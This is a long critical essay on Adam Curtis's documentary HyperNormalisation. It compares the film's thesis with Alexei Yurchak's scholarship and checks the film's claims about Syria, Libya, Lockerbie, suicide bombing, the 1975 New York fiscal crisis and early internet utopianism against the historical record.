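# Adam Curtis's "HyperNormalisation" (2016): its argument and the evidence for it

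## The film, its thesis and the Soviet idea behind its title

*HyperNormalisation* is a 166-minute documentary by the British journalist and film-maker Adam Curtis. The BBC released it on its streaming service, iPlayer, on 16 October 2016, about three weeks before Americans elected Donald Trump as President. Curtis argues that since the 1970s Western politicians, financiers and computer enthusiasts have given up on a world they found too complicated and replaced it with a simpler and partly false one, and that the public and most of their own opponents have gone along with them. He took his title from the work of Alexei Yurchak, an anthropologist from Leningrad who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Yurchak coined the word to describe what happened to official language in the late Soviet Union. Curtis gave it a different meaning, which is now the more common one.

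### How Curtis made the film

Curtis was 70 when Hannah Ewens interviewed him for *Documentarian Adam Curtis* (2025), and he has made films for the BBC since the early 1980s. His series include *Pandora's Box* (1992), about faith in technical planning, *The Century of the Self* (2002), about Freud's influence on advertising and politics, and *The Power of Nightmares* (2004), about the political uses of terrorism. According to the historian Todd Scarth in *Adam Curtis' Spooky Carnival*, Curtis spends countless hours fast-forwarding through the BBC's enormous archive, cuts what he finds into rapid montages, sets them to music that often clashes with the pictures, and narrates them himself with the easy authority of a BBC announcer. For *HyperNormalisation* he also used material from YouTube and Hollywood films, as David Deamer notes in *Archive Rushes* (2018).

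Films made this way are cheap. Curtis does his own editing, and he told Dan Schindel, in *Documentary Reporting Has Become So Rigid*, that a blanket agreement gives the BBC the rights to most of the music he wants. The budget for *HyperNormalisation* is unclear. The film's TMDB page, which users edit, lists $36,501, while other online references give $80,000. Either figure seems plausible given the £17,500 that The Spectator Australia reports for *Shifty*, his 2025 series.

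Curtis chose to release *HyperNormalisation* directly on iPlayer, which the BBC had launched in 2007 so that viewers could catch up on programmes they had missed. According to Deamer, he told a gathering of BBC executives that they could use the service more adventurously, for new work, and had a commission the next day. That first became *Bitter Lake* (2015), a film about Afghanistan that he cut from the unedited tapes of BBC news crews. It drew more than 1.8 million requests, according to Advanced Television's *Curtis movie to premiere on iPlayer* (2016). Without a broadcast slot to fill, Curtis could let *HyperNormalisation* run to nearly three hours and leave a good deal unexplained. In The Register's *Hypernormalisation* (2016) he compared it to a book with chapters that people can watch however they want, and he told Schindel that anyone who misses a reference can pause the film and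 look it up on Google. This is rather generous to himself because, as Scarth points out, the films contain no references, and a viewer has no way to follow up most of what Curtis says.

### The thesis in five steps

Curtis gives most of his argument in the first two minutes, in a narration that Scarth and Dawn's *Have You Been HyperNormalised?* (2017) both transcribe. Set out in order, it goes like this:

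1. From the mid-1970s the people in charge faced a world too complex for them to control.
2. Rather than face it, politicians, financiers and "technological utopians" (Curtis's name for those who saw computer networks as a free space outside politics) built a simpler version of the world in order to hang on to power. Curtis calls this the fake world.
3. The public went along with it "because the simplicity was reassuring".
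4. Radicals, artists and musicians thought they were attacking the system, but they had retreated into make-believe as well, and so their opposition had no effect.
5. The forces that the fake world left out kept growing, and they have now broken into it in the form of suicide bombs, waves of refugees, Brexit and Trump.

The rest of the film fills in these steps with stories of bankers taking over New York's finances, the Reagan administration making a villain of Muammar Gaddafi, computers that were supposed to manage society, and the American left retreating into the self. Curtis told Schindel that he starts in 1975 because that year power began to move from politicians to finance in New York, while in the Middle East the United States failed to settle the Palestinian question. He admits that the date is arbitrary, and says he is telling stories that "dramatically illustrate" his argument,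 not offering a comprehensive history.

That defence covers only part of his argument. The second step is a claim about motive, that leaders simplified the world in order to keep power, but the same footage would fit equally well if they had done so out of haste, ignorance or honest error. The third step is a claim about what several hundred million people thought, and archive news film could not provide much evidence for that. This step therefore relies heavily on the Soviet comparison, as a case where an entire population is supposed to have already lived inside a fake world.

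Curtis tells the Soviet story early in the film. By the 1980s, he says, everyone in the Soviet Union knew that what their leaders told them was not real, because they could see the economy falling apart. Everyone still pretended it was, because no one could imagine anything else. He attributes the name for this condition to "one Soviet writer". POV Magazine's *Anticipating a Reckoning* describes the parallel he intends, that people in the West have little faith in their parties and media but cannot picture a meaningfully better world.

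This appealing comparison does not match the third step. In the opening narration, people accept the fake world because it comforts them, so presumably they at least half believe in it. In the Soviet passage, they believe none of it and go along because they have no alternative. Curtis moves between these accounts without choosing one. The difference matters in practice because people who take comfort in a false story may change course when they learn it is false, which can't happen if they already knew.

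### What Yurchak meant

Yurchak (2005), in *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More*, wrote about the last generation to grow up under Soviet rule. He starts with the party-state's official public language, used in speeches, editorials, slogans and resolutions, which he calls "authoritative discourse", following the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin. Stalin had authority over this language and corrected it. After he died in 1953, nobody could take over that role, and officials learned that the safest way to write a text was to repeat the wording of earlier ones.

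The result was what Yurchak calls hypernormalisation. The blogger Jacob Filipp copied the definition from page 50 of the book into his online reading notes. Officials standardised the language at every level, from single phrases to whole narratives, until standardising became "an end in itself" and produced "fixed and cumbersome forms of language". Often people did not interpret these forms literally, and often they could not easily have done so. Yurchak draws on a distinction from the philosophy of language between the constative side of an utterance, which is what it states about the world, truly or falsely, and the performative side, which is what someone does by uttering it. He argues that in late socialism the constative side became less fixed while the performative side became more important.

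At a meeting of the Komsomol, the Communist youth league, the secretary might read out a resolution in the usual phrases while a young woman in the back row reads a novel under the desk. When she hears "Who is in favour?", she raises her hand, then goes back to her novel. She can't be said to believe the resolution, because she hasn't heard it, and she is hardly pretending to believe it, since nobody in the room takes her raised hand as a statement of her opinions. Still, the vote lets the secretary send the district office a record of a proper meeting, keeps the league going, and leaves the young woman a member in good standing, free to spend her evenings as she likes.

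Filipp's notes give similar examples from the book. Members had to criticize one another a certain amount, and "normal people" understood that it wasn't personal. Komsomol committee members would leave work on an errand to the district party office, finish it, and spend the rest of the day at a museum, still officially on business. Zealous activists, who took the official phrases as literally true, and dissidents, who took them as literally false, made everyone else uneasy.

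Yurchak calls the stance of many of the others *vnye*, meaning "outside". Someone living *vnye* neither supported nor opposed the system, and pursued friendships, music or study in the space the rituals left free. He therefore refuses to divide Soviet life into official and unofficial, or truth and lie. In *Interview with Alexei Yurchak*, Andres Kurg says that in Yurchak's account the stagnant language of the party-state and the inventive language people used elsewhere depend on each other. Yurchak also insists that the values and ideals of socialism were "genuinely important" to many citizens, even as they bent its rules every day.

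### What Curtis loses and what he keeps

Yurchak coined the term at an American university, years after the Soviet Union had ended, to describe a feature of Soviet language. The phrase "one Soviet writer" is therefore misleading as well as vague, because it suggests someone describing the system's problems from inside while it still existed. Scarth thinks Curtis probably fails to acknowledge Yurchak adequately. But in Scarth's own summary of the book, people choose to live with what they know to be a lie under a system that was clearly dying, which is Curtis's story rather than Yurchak's. The film has evidently changed how people, including scholars, read the book.

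If Yurchak is right, Curtis loses his precedent, because most Soviet people, most of the time, did not compare the official phrases with reality and so were not knowingly pretending. They were not waiting for the end either. The anthropologist Katherine Verdery, who endorsed Yurchak's book, says they experienced their system as immutable and yet were not surprised when it ended. Yurchak's account also weakens the idea that fake language produces paralysis, because the fixed forms left people room to act. In one of Filipp's examples, amateur rock musicians could play because Komsomol committees put on their concerts as celebrations of Communist holidays. On Filipp's reading of the book's last chapters, the system was flexible because it looked eternal, and it collapsed once Gorbachev allowed people to change the official phrases and ask what they meant.

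Memory may partly explain why the story of universal pretence sounds so right, even to people who were there. Stephen Collier, another academic admirer of the book, highlights Yurchak's finding that many Russians remember being far more critical of the Soviet Union than they were at the time. A Radio Svoboda interview with Yurchak from 2023, translated in Postsocialism's *Alexei Yurchak*, provides a fair example. The journalist recalled that under Brezhnev disbelief was universal and everyone was pretending, then asked Yurchak what it had been, "if not a pretence". Yurchak began his answer by discussing the words "believe" and "do not believe".

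Much of Curtis's argument does not rely on the Soviet comparison, because his claims about Syria, Libya and the banks depend on the evidence from those places and would be no truer if Soviet citizens had all been secret cynics. Yurchak also offers stronger support than Curtis used for one important point, that people can keep a political system going by taking part in its rituals, whatever they privately think. The fourth step of the argument, on the harm done by withdrawing from politics, may be stronger than Yurchak's cheerful examples suggest. In Meduza's *It's impossible for the system not to change* (2022), an interview from the first months of the full-scale war in Ukraine, the interviewer observed that many Russians had thought state propaganda too crude to work on anyone, and asked why living *vnye*, if it was a form of resistance, had not protected them.

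Sheila Fitzpatrick, a leading historian of the Soviet Union, reviewed Yurchak's book in the London Review of Books in 2006. She liked it and thought it deserved any prize for the year's best title, but found the first hundred pages or so weighed down by theory. She wrote that Yurchak has "something of his own to say" and merely feels obliged to legitimate it by citing authorities. She also treated him as a postmodernist and took his book to be an explanation of the Soviet collapse. Yurchak objected to both in a letter. He replied that he had never held that language is the only reality, only that official language had lost its hold on the varied realities around it. He also said he had set out to explain the conditions that made a collapse possible while nobody expected one, rather than why it happened. The German-language site dekoder sides with him and calls her favourable review a misreading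 of the book's central assumptions.

The second half of that reply also counts against Curtis, since he too treats hypernormalisation as a symptom of a system about to fail. Filipp notes that Yurchak's book contains almost nothing about parents, minorities or people with adult responsibilities. Its findings about young people with time for rock music may not apply to a factory worker with three children, so neither man can safely make claims about "everyone".

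### The word in America

The word became popular in the United States in 2025, as Trump began his second term, and few of the people who took it up were referring to grammar. In January, the Progressive's *Hypernormal Hypnosis* (2025) described a time when "hypernormalization dawns on more of us", as though it were a condition people wake up to. In May, the *Guardian* ran an article by Adrienne Matei on the dissonance of living an ordinary life while systems crumble. Both articles use the word in a sense close to Curtis's.

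Other uses of the word moved further from its original meaning. The YouTube series *Wisecrack Edition* had put out an explainer in March, and according to the summary in TheTVDB's *The Soviet Strategy Fueling America's Decline* (2025), the lack of any coherent sense "is actually the point". That makes hypernormalisation a deliberate tactic of confusion, which neither Yurchak nor Curtis meant by the word. *Hyper Normalized*, in the newsletter New Rules Media, uses it for the process by which Americans come to accept fascism as normal, so "hyper" adds little more than emphasis. The exception is Francis Martin's *Word*, a short entry in the magazine *Kinfolk*, which starts with words that ideological use had emptied of meaning and only then moves on to citizens who acted as if the state still worked.

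Yurchak had long before made his own comparison with America, which concerned language. In *American Stiob* (2010), Boyer and Yurchak examined a late-Soviet style of parody called *stiob*, whose practitioners copied official speech so exactly that audiences often could not tell mockery from support. They argued that it helps explain political culture in the West, where politicians and broadcasters had also begun to repeat set forms. The journal's companion page, Cultural Anthropology's *American Stiob*, includes a photograph of the studio of Stephen Colbert, the comedian who for years played a deadpan conservative pundit on American television.

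## Syria, Gaddafi and the claim that America invented an enemy

Curtis's strongest example of people creating a fake world is the Reagan administration. He says American officials could not face what Syria had done to them in Lebanon, so they turned Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler of Libya, into "a fake terrorist mastermind". This claim is easier to test than his claims about what whole populations believed, because it concerns particular bombings, and judges in several countries have heard evidence about them.

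### Curtis's version

In 1975 Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, wanted to keep the Middle East stable by balancing its powers against each other, as nuclear deterrence had done in the Cold War. A united Arab world would have upset the balance, so Kissinger persuaded Egypt to sign a separate agreement with Israel, while he let President Hafez al-Assad of Syria believe that a wider peace was coming that would include the Palestinian refugees. When Assad found out, he warned Kissinger that he had released demons hidden under the surface of the Arab world. In Curtis's telling, Assad wanted revenge from then on.

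Assad's chance came in 1982, when Israel invaded Lebanon, its Christian allies massacred Palestinians in the refugee camps, and Reagan sent marines to Beirut as peacekeepers. Assad thought the marines were part of a plot against the Arabs. He allied himself with Ayatollah Khomeini's Iran and adopted its new weapon, the human bomb, which Khomeini had developed from Shia mourning rituals and used in his war with Iraq. In October 1983 suicide bombers killed 241 Americans at the marine barracks in Beirut. Reagan withdrew the marines within four months, and his Secretary of State, George Shultz, explained that the administration had been "paralysed by the complexity that we faced".

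The American government now needed a simpler enemy. Gunmen attacked Rome and Vienna airports in 1985, and a bomb exploded in a Berlin discotheque in 1986. Reagan blamed Gaddafi for the attacks and bombed Libya, although European security services told him that the evidence pointed to Syria. Investigators again suspected Syria after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, then switched to Libya just as America and Britain wanted Assad's help against Saddam Hussein.

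Meanwhile, suicide bombing spread. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Hamas members to a mountain in southern Lebanon, where Hezbollah taught them its methods, and the bombings that followed wrecked the peace process. After 9/11, Western leaders invaded Iraq to remove Saddam Hussein, because they had learned from the Gaddafi story to think of terrorism as the work of evil tyrants. Bashar al-Assad, Hafez's son, sent jihadists over the border to fight the invading troops. George Bush and Tony Blair needed good news and made Gaddafi their friend, but in 2011 their successors helped to overthrow him.

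This is a good story, largely because it traces thirty years of disasters to one act of evasion. Its opening is right about Kissinger, whose Sinai agreement of September 1975 did take Egypt, the strongest Arab state, out of the front against Israel. But Assad's actions make it unlikely that justice for the Palestinians was his ruling passion. In 1976 he sent his army into Lebanon to stop the Palestinians and their left-wing allies from winning the civil war there, and in 1983 he helped a rebel Palestinian faction drive out Yasser Arafat.

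Curtis also gets the order of events wrong. Assad had sided with Iran since Iraq invaded it in 1980, largely because he and Saddam Hussein were bitter rivals, so he cannot have made the alliance to expel marines who arrived two years later.

### Rome, Vienna and Berlin

The gunmen who killed 19 people at Rome and Vienna airports on 27 December 1985 belonged to the organisation of Abu Nidal, a Palestinian who had broken with Arafat and worked for several Arab governments in turn. Abu Nidal had offices in Damascus at the time. The surviving attacker in Rome told Italian interrogators that he had trained in the Syrian-controlled part of Lebanon. His statement is the basis of the Italian view that Curtis reports.

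There was evidence against Libya too. Tunisia traced the Vienna attackers' Tunisian passports to Libya, where the authorities had confiscated such passports from migrant workers. Libya's news agency called the attacks heroic. Patrick Seale, a British journalist who wrote biographies of Assad and Abu Nidal, later reported that sources close to Abu Nidal said Libyan intelligence had supplied the weapons. An Italian court convicted Abu Nidal in his absence in 1988, but the conviction did not settle which state had helped him, and quite possibly both Syria and Libya did.

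In one of the film's best exchanges, an interviewer asks an American official why Reagan called the evidence against Libya "irrefutable" when the official calls it "circumstantial, but very strong". Reagan did overstate what he knew, but Curtis overstates in the other direction when he tells viewers that there "seemed to be no evidence" against Gaddafi.

Curtis is wrong about the Berlin bombing. The bomb at the La Belle discotheque on 5 April 1986 killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman and injured more than 200 people. After German reunification, prosecutors gained access to the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, which had been watching the Libyan embassy in East Berlin. In November 2001 a Berlin court convicted four people, including a Libyan who had worked at that embassy. The judges found that members of the Libyan secret service and the embassy had planned the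 attack. They ruled that it had not been proven that Gaddafi personally ordered it, and they complained that the American and German governments had withheld intelligence. In 2004 Libya agreed to pay $35 million to non-American victims.

This verdict came fifteen years before *HyperNormalisation*, but Curtis leaves it out, so his viewers hear only what European agencies believed in 1986. Those agencies had a decent reason to suspect Syria. A week before La Belle, a bomb went off at the German-Arab Friendship Society in West Berlin, and in that case a court did find that the explosives came from the Syrian embassy. Nezar Hindawi, the brother of one of the bombers, had help from Syrian officials when he tried to blow up an Israeli airliner leaving London that April.

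Britain and the United States did confront Syria, which counts against the theory that the West could not bear to. When a British court convicted Hindawi in October 1986, Britain broke off relations with Damascus and the United States withdrew its ambassador. American aircraft had also attacked Syrian positions in Lebanon in December 1983, losing two planes, and Washington had listed Syria as a state sponsor of terrorism since 1979.

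Curtis has better evidence for why Reagan bombed Libya rather than Syria. A former official tells him that Libya was "more vulnerable than Syria and Iran", with fewer friends in the Arab world and less Soviet support. This is good evidence about how Washington chose its target, but it doesn't help establish who bombed the discotheque.

### Lockerbie

The evidence against Libya is more open to dispute in the Lockerbie bombing. Pan Am Flight 103 blew up over the Scottish town on 21 December 1988, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The first suspects were members of a Palestinian group based in Damascus. West German police had caught them two months earlier with bombs built into radio-cassette players. Iran had a motive, since an American warship had shot down an Iranian airliner that July.

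In 2001 three Scottish judges, sitting without a jury in the Netherlands, convicted the Libyan intelligence officer Abdelbaset al-Megrahi of the Lockerbie bombing and acquitted his co-accused, Al Amin Khalifa Fhimah. The case against Megrahi was circumstantial. A fragment of circuit board matched timers that a Swiss firm had sold to Libya, and clothes in the bomb suitcase came from a shop in Malta. The judges concluded that the suitcase began its journey in Malta while Megrahi was there on a false passport. The shopkeeper, Tony Gauci, picked him out as resembling the buyer.

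Gauci's evidence is the weakest part of the case against Megrahi. In 2007 the Scottish Criminal Cases Review Commission, which examines possible wrongful convictions, found that he had seen a magazine photograph of Megrahi shortly before the identification parade. It also doubted that Megrahi was in Malta on the day the clothes were bought. American officials later paid Gauci a large reward. Critics have also argued that the coating on the circuit board did not match the Swiss firm's stock. Megrahi dropped his second appeal in 2009, shortly before Scotland released him on compassionate grounds, and died in 2012. His family then appealed, and the Scottish High Court upheld the conviction in 2021.

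Curtis handles Lockerbie more carefully than the Berlin bombing, attributing the Syrian theory to "many journalists and politicians". But he introduces the theory by saying that Assad "wanted revenge" and then cutting to the bomb. He explains the switch to Libya by America's need for Assad's help against Iraq. However, investigators matched the timer fragment in June 1990, and Iraq did not invade Kuwait until August. That need may still have made the new finding welcome, and the indictments came only in November 1991.

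Curtis then says that Gaddafi "confessed" in return for an end to sanctions. FBC News' *Lockerbie bombing trial postponed by US judge days before start* (2026), a Reuters report, similarly describes Libya as having accepted responsibility for the attack in 2003. But in its letter to the UN Security Council that August, Libya accepted responsibility only for the actions of its officials and did not say that it had carried out the bombing. Gaddafi's son Saif says in the film that they wrote the letter to get out of a "nightmare" and did not believe they had done it. His account shows that the settlement was partly a performance, but not that Libya was innocent, because a guilty government would have had the same reasons to deny the bombing.

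American prosecutors accuse another Libyan intelligence operative, Abu Agila Masud, of building the Lockerbie bomb, and his trial may add to the evidence. They rely partly on a confession that he allegedly gave to a Libyan police officer in 2012, the year after Gaddafi fell. According to DW's *Libyan who allegedly built Lockerbie bomb is in US custody*, Libya had previously held him over the Berlin discotheque bombing, so his case connects two of the attacks that Curtis discusses. Masud denies the charges. *Lockerbie bombing suspect's confession hangs in the balance amid claims of duress* (Combs, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the jury should hear the confession.

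Judge Dabney Friedrich has also pressed the prosecution about its documents, many of which come from foreign archives. In August 2026 she told prosecutors to "proceed at your own peril" over the documents' authentication (Combs, 2026, *Judge in Lockerbie trial tells prosecutors 'proceed at your own peril'*). Days later, with jury selection about to begin, she postponed the trial so that the defence could examine newly discovered evidence. STV News reported a new date of 11 January 2027 (*US 'confident' postponed Lockerbie bombing trial will go ahead in new year*). After a further hearing in September, Combs also reported that the trial would start in 2027 (Combs, 2026, *Lockerbie bombing suspect's trial to start in 2027*).

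The filings listed in the US Department of Justice's *PanAm 103 Case Information* show that the two sides were still arguing over Stasi documents in November. STV News says Masud was extradited from Libya to the US in 2022, but his lawyers argue that this was an illegal rendition, meaning a transfer outside the normal legal process. An acquittal would damage the case against Libya, but it would not show that Syria carried out the bombing.

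Curtis omits another attack that a theory of Libyan innocence would have to explain, the bombing of the French airliner UTA Flight 772. A suitcase bomb destroyed the plane over Niger in September 1989 and killed 170 people. Ten years later, a Paris court convicted six Libyans in their absence, including Gaddafi's brother-in-law.

### Where suicide bombing came from

Curtis says that with the barracks bombing Assad brought suicide attacks "to the West for the first time". By then the method was already established in Lebanon. In December 1981 a suicide car bomber destroyed the Iraqi embassy in Beirut, an attack historians usually link to an Iraqi Shia party backed by Iran. In November 1982 a teenager drove a car bomb into the Israeli headquarters in Tyre. In April 1983 another bomber hit the US embassy in Beirut and killed 63 people. Curtis also gets the barracks attack wrong, since only one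 of the two trucks hit the marines. The other hit a different building and killed 58 French paratroopers.

Curtis says that Hezbollah was "very much under the control of Syria", but most historians give Iran the larger role. Its Revolutionary Guards trained the Lebanese militants who became Hezbollah, and in 2003 an American federal judge, Royce Lamberth, found Iran responsible for the barracks bombing. He heard evidence of an intercepted message in which Tehran told its ambassador in Damascus to arrange an attack on the marines. Iran did not defend the case, so no defence lawyers challenged this evidence. Syria's part was still essential, because the Guards reached Lebanon through Syrian territory with Assad's permission. But Assad never fully controlled Hezbollah. In February 1987 Syrian soldiers shot dead more than twenty of its members in Beirut.

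The religious explanation is weaker still. The political scientist Robert Pape identified 38 of the suicide attackers in 1980s Lebanon. Only eight were Islamists, while 27 came from communist and other left-wing groups and three were Christians. Shia mourning rituals also can't explain why the Tamil Tigers, a secular separatist movement in Sri Lanka, took up suicide attacks in 1987 and soon used them more than anyone else. Pape's finding supports Curtis in one respect, since several of the secular Lebanese parties were close to Damascus.

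Curtis says Hamas went further than Hezbollah because it targeted civilians, "something Hezbollah had never done". This is false. Militants linked to Hezbollah kidnapped journalists, teachers and clergymen in Beirut in the 1980s. In July 1994, three months before the Tel Aviv bus bombing that Curtis shows, a bomb at a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires killed 85 people. Argentina's highest criminal court ruled in 2024 that Hezbollah had carried out the attack on Iran's orders.

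The story of the 415 deportees is better supported. The men met Hezbollah members in Lebanon, and many writers think they learned from them. However, Hamas carried out its first suicide car bombing in the West Bank in April 1993, while the deportees were still in Lebanon, so its bomb-makers at home did not need to wait for them to return. Curtis also leaves out two Israelis who did much to shape what followed. Baruch Goldstein murdered 29 Muslims at prayer in Hebron in February 1994, and Hamas described its first bombings inside Israel as retaliation. Yigal Amir assassinated Yitzhak Rabin, the Prime Minister who had signed the Oslo accords, in November 1995. Curtis attributes Benjamin Netanyahu's election victory in 1996 to the bombings alone.

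Curtis could have made a stronger connection to 9/11. The 9/11 Commission reported that al-Qaeda members went to Lebanon for explosives training in 1993, and that Osama bin Laden took a particular interest in truck bombs like the one that killed the marines. Curtis's claim about Iraq is also well supported. In 2007, near the Iraqi town of Sinjar, American forces captured the personnel records of several hundred foreign fighters who had entered through Syria. It is harder to establish how far Bashar al-Assad directed this traffic rather than letting it pass.

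### Perception management

Curtis uses "perception management" for a programme of telling dramatic stories, true or not, that saved politicians from dealing with the real world. The Reagan administration did some of this. In August 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, proposed a campaign of real and invented events to convince Gaddafi that his own officers were plotting against him and that America was about to strike again. American newspapers reported some of it as fact. Bob Woodward exposed the plan in the *Washington Post* in October, and the State Department's chief spokesman resigned. This is the strongest evidence that officials lied about Libya, but Poindexter proposed the plan four months after the bombing raid, mainly to frighten Gaddafi.

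An example from Latin America fits Curtis's claim better. From 1983 a State Department office for "public diplomacy" promoted the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, partly by helping to prepare newspaper articles that outsiders published under their own names. Congress's auditors concluded in 1987 that the office had engaged in "prohibited, covert propaganda". The government was deceiving its own public, as Curtis says. But it did so to win money from Congress for a war, which doesn't obviously support his claim that politicians retreated from the world.

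The oddest example is Paul Bennewitz, a businessman who lived beside an air base in New Mexico and noticed strange lights and signals there. A former Air Force investigator tells Curtis that his unit encouraged Bennewitz to believe in aliens so that he would not uncover secret work on the base. Curtis hedges this claim, saying that the government "might have been making it all up" and repeating "it is alleged". He is right to be cautious, because the main witness says that his job used to involve deceiving people.

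Reporting since then has made the general idea more credible. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Pentagon review had found that an Air Force colonel gave fake flying saucer photographs to a bar owner near Area 51, the Nevada test site, to hide the development of stealth aircraft. The review also found that for decades some officers joining secret programmes had received a fake briefing about alien technology, apparently as a hazing ritual. Neither finding confirms what happened to Bennewitz, whose dealings with the base began in 1980, before Reagan took office. Both also suggest more limited motives than the one Curtis proposes.

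Curtis at first hedges his claims about the UFOs, but about three minutes later he says without qualification that the administration was blurring fact and fiction "both with Colonel Gaddafi and with the UFOs". He never hedges his claims about Gaddafi. He is thus more cautious about the UFO story, which later reporting has partly supported, than about the Gaddafi story, which a German court had already contradicted.

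His Iraq example raises a different difficulty, because it seems to show officials being deceived, which is nearly the opposite of knowingly building a fake world. In September 2002 the head of MI6 told Blair about a source who claimed to know of Iraqi nerve agents in glass containers. The Chilcot inquiry's report of July 2016 noted that this detail resembled a scene in *The Rock*, a 1996 action film. Curtis quotes the report as saying that the informant had "obviously" seen the film, but the inquiry's own wording is less firm. MI6 later decided that the source had been lying. If so, the source fooled MI6, and ministers who badly wanted evidence were too ready to accept it, which was a serious failure.

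The rehabilitation of Gaddafi is Curtis's strongest example. Gaddafi and Western governments both gained from exaggerating the weapons he gave up in December 2003. Curtis understates them a little when he describes only old mustard gas in leaking barrels. Libya had also bought centrifuges and a nuclear bomb design, though it was nowhere near a working bomb. A public relations firm then took $3 million to present Gaddafi as a thinker, and brought Western intellectuals to Tripoli to talk to him. The sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote that he left "enlivened and encouraged". Documents that emerged after Gaddafi's fall showed that MI6 had helped deliver one of his opponents, Abdel Hakim Belhaj, and Belhaj's pregnant wife to a Libyan prison in 2004. The British government apologised in 2018.

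### A convenient enemy

The phrase "fake terrorist mastermind" and Curtis's later remark that the West "created" Gaddafi as a villain both depend on Libya having been innocent. Libya's role in the Berlin bombing is enough to refute both claims. They are also hard to reconcile with the film's own account, in which Gaddafi arms the IRA.

A more modest version of the claim is easier to defend. Reagan faced several governments that sponsored terrorism, bombed the one least able to retaliate, and overstated his evidence. Gaddafi enjoyed the attention and exaggerated how dangerous he was, which Curtis describes well as "a cycle of mutual reinforcement". All of this could be true even if Gaddafi was guilty. It supports the view that leaders simplify the world when it suits them, but gives much less support to the idea that they had lost touch with it, because choosing the weaker enemy required a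 fairly clear understanding of Syria.

The fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 has not yet changed what is known about Syria's role in the 1980s. Researchers have mostly used his government's files to document torture and killing in its prisons, and no published document appears to settle who ordered the Beirut bombing or to tie Syria to Lockerbie. His fall bears more directly on Curtis's account of the Iraq war. Curtis said in 2016 that the jihadists whom Bashar let loose on the Americans would "come back to try to destroy him". Ahmed al-Sharaa, who led the offensive that took Damascus and then became president, had left Syria in 2003 to fight in Iraq and later joined al-Qaeda there. It is unclear whether Assad's intelligence services helped him cross the border.

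## Banks, computers and chatbots as ways to keep society stable

Curtis begins two stories in 1975. While Kissinger and Assad argued in Damascus, he says, bankers in New York discovered that they could run a city without its politicians. He then traces this idea through the early internet, the theory of risk, an investment firm's computer and online recommendation systems. Each was supposed to keep something stable, and by the end of the film, in Curtis's account, politics has become "just part of a wider system of managing the world".

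### The bankers of New York

In the film's account, banks lend New York more and more money for thirty years, then one day do not turn up at a sale of the city's notes. They demand control of the city to protect their loans. The President refuses to help, and a committee of nine, eight of them bankers, takes over the city's finances. Thousands of teachers, police officers and firefighters lose their jobs. Nobody resists, because the radicals of the 1960s have turned to art and music and are watching the decay with "a cool detachment".

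The cuts were real, and some lasted. The City University, free since 1847, started charging tuition in 1976. But Curtis leaves out why the banks stopped lending. In February 1975 their lawyers asked the city to prove that enough tax was coming in to repay the notes, and officials could not. For years they had counted everyday expenses as capital spending and entered income that was unlikely to arrive. In 1977 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reported that the city had misled investors, and that big banks had kept selling its notes to the public while reducing their own holdings. Curtis could have used this as a clear example of powerful people relying on a false picture, but it doesn't fit his dates. The city had been using false accounts for years before 1975, when they stopped persuading banks to lend.

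He is also wrong about the committee. New York State created the Municipal Assistance Corporation in June 1975 to borrow on the city's behalf. Its leading figure, Felix Rohatyn, was an investment banker, but its nine members also included a political scientist, a former US housing secretary, a former federal judge and the president of the telephone company. A second body, the Emergency Financial Control Board, gained power over the city's budget in September. The governor chaired it, and elected officials held four of its seven seats. The banks had enormous influence because the city needed to borrow, but they used it through politicians rather than replacing them. President Ford also gave way, and in December he signed a law lending the city up to $2.3 billion a year.

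New Yorkers did resist, although Curtis says that "no-one opposed the bankers" just after showing a man on camera who calls them slobs. Thousands of union members demonstrated outside First National City Bank that June, and sanitation workers walked out in July. In Brooklyn, residents occupied a firehouse that the city wanted to close and stayed for more than a year. The historian Kim Phillips-Fein describes much of this resistance, which mostly failed to stop the cuts, in *Fear City* (2017). After hard bargaining, the unions then put billions of dollars of their members' pension money into the rescue. Such bargaining is the kind of politics that Curtis says had ended.

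### A free place with a credit record

Curtis's main technological utopian is John Perry Barlow, who once wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow told governments to keep out of a new world where anyone could speak without fear. In the film, two young hackers called Phiber Optik and Acid Phreak think this is a fantasy. They break into the computers of TRW, a company that held credit data on millions of Americans, and publish Barlow's credit history to show him who has power online.

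These events happened in the opposite order. The hackers posted Barlow's credit record in December 1989, during an online debate organised by *Harper's Magazine*, and he wrote the Declaration in February 1996. By his own account in *Crime and Puzzlement* (1990), he had annoyed Phiber Optik by comparing hackers to skateboarders, and Optik replied by posting the record. Barlow later met the two hackers and rather liked them. In 1990 he helped to found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, partly because the Secret Service was raiding hackers' homes.

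The correct order of events doesn't make Barlow look better. He aimed the Declaration at governments, just after Congress had passed a law against indecency online, and wrote little about companies that collect personal data, even though he had learned six years earlier how much information one of them held on him. Curtis's suspicion that utopian talk helped to hide corporate power is therefore still plausible, although the hackers seem to have acted mainly out of wounded pride.

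### Beck and the politics of avoiding risk

After the Soviet collapse, Curtis says, politicians gave up trying to change the world and tried only to foresee and avoid dangers. He attributes this picture to the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, whose *Risk Society* came out in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. Beck argued that industrial societies had once fought mainly over how to share wealth, but were increasingly fighting over dangers created by producing it. Nobody could properly insure against radiation or toxic chemicals, and ordinary people needed experts even to detect them. He called the utopia of such a society "peculiarly negative and defensive", since its members hope chiefly to prevent the worst.

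So Curtis has a real basis for his gloomy summary, but he leaves out part of Beck's argument. Beck thought politics was moving out of parliaments and into citizens' groups, courts, laboratories and consumer boycotts, which he called "subpolitics". He later wrote *The Reinvention of Politics* and campaigned for a more democratic European Union. Curtis also credits him with the phrase "a runaway world", which is better known as a title used by Anthony Giddens, the sociologist who visited Gaddafi.

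### Aladdin and the gambler

Curtis's example of risk management is Aladdin, the computer system of the investment firm BlackRock. Larry Fink started BlackRock after losing $100 million while working at a bank in 1986, and he was determined never to let that happen again. According to Curtis, Aladdin compares current events with those of the past fifty years, detects coming disasters and "moves the investments" to avoid them.

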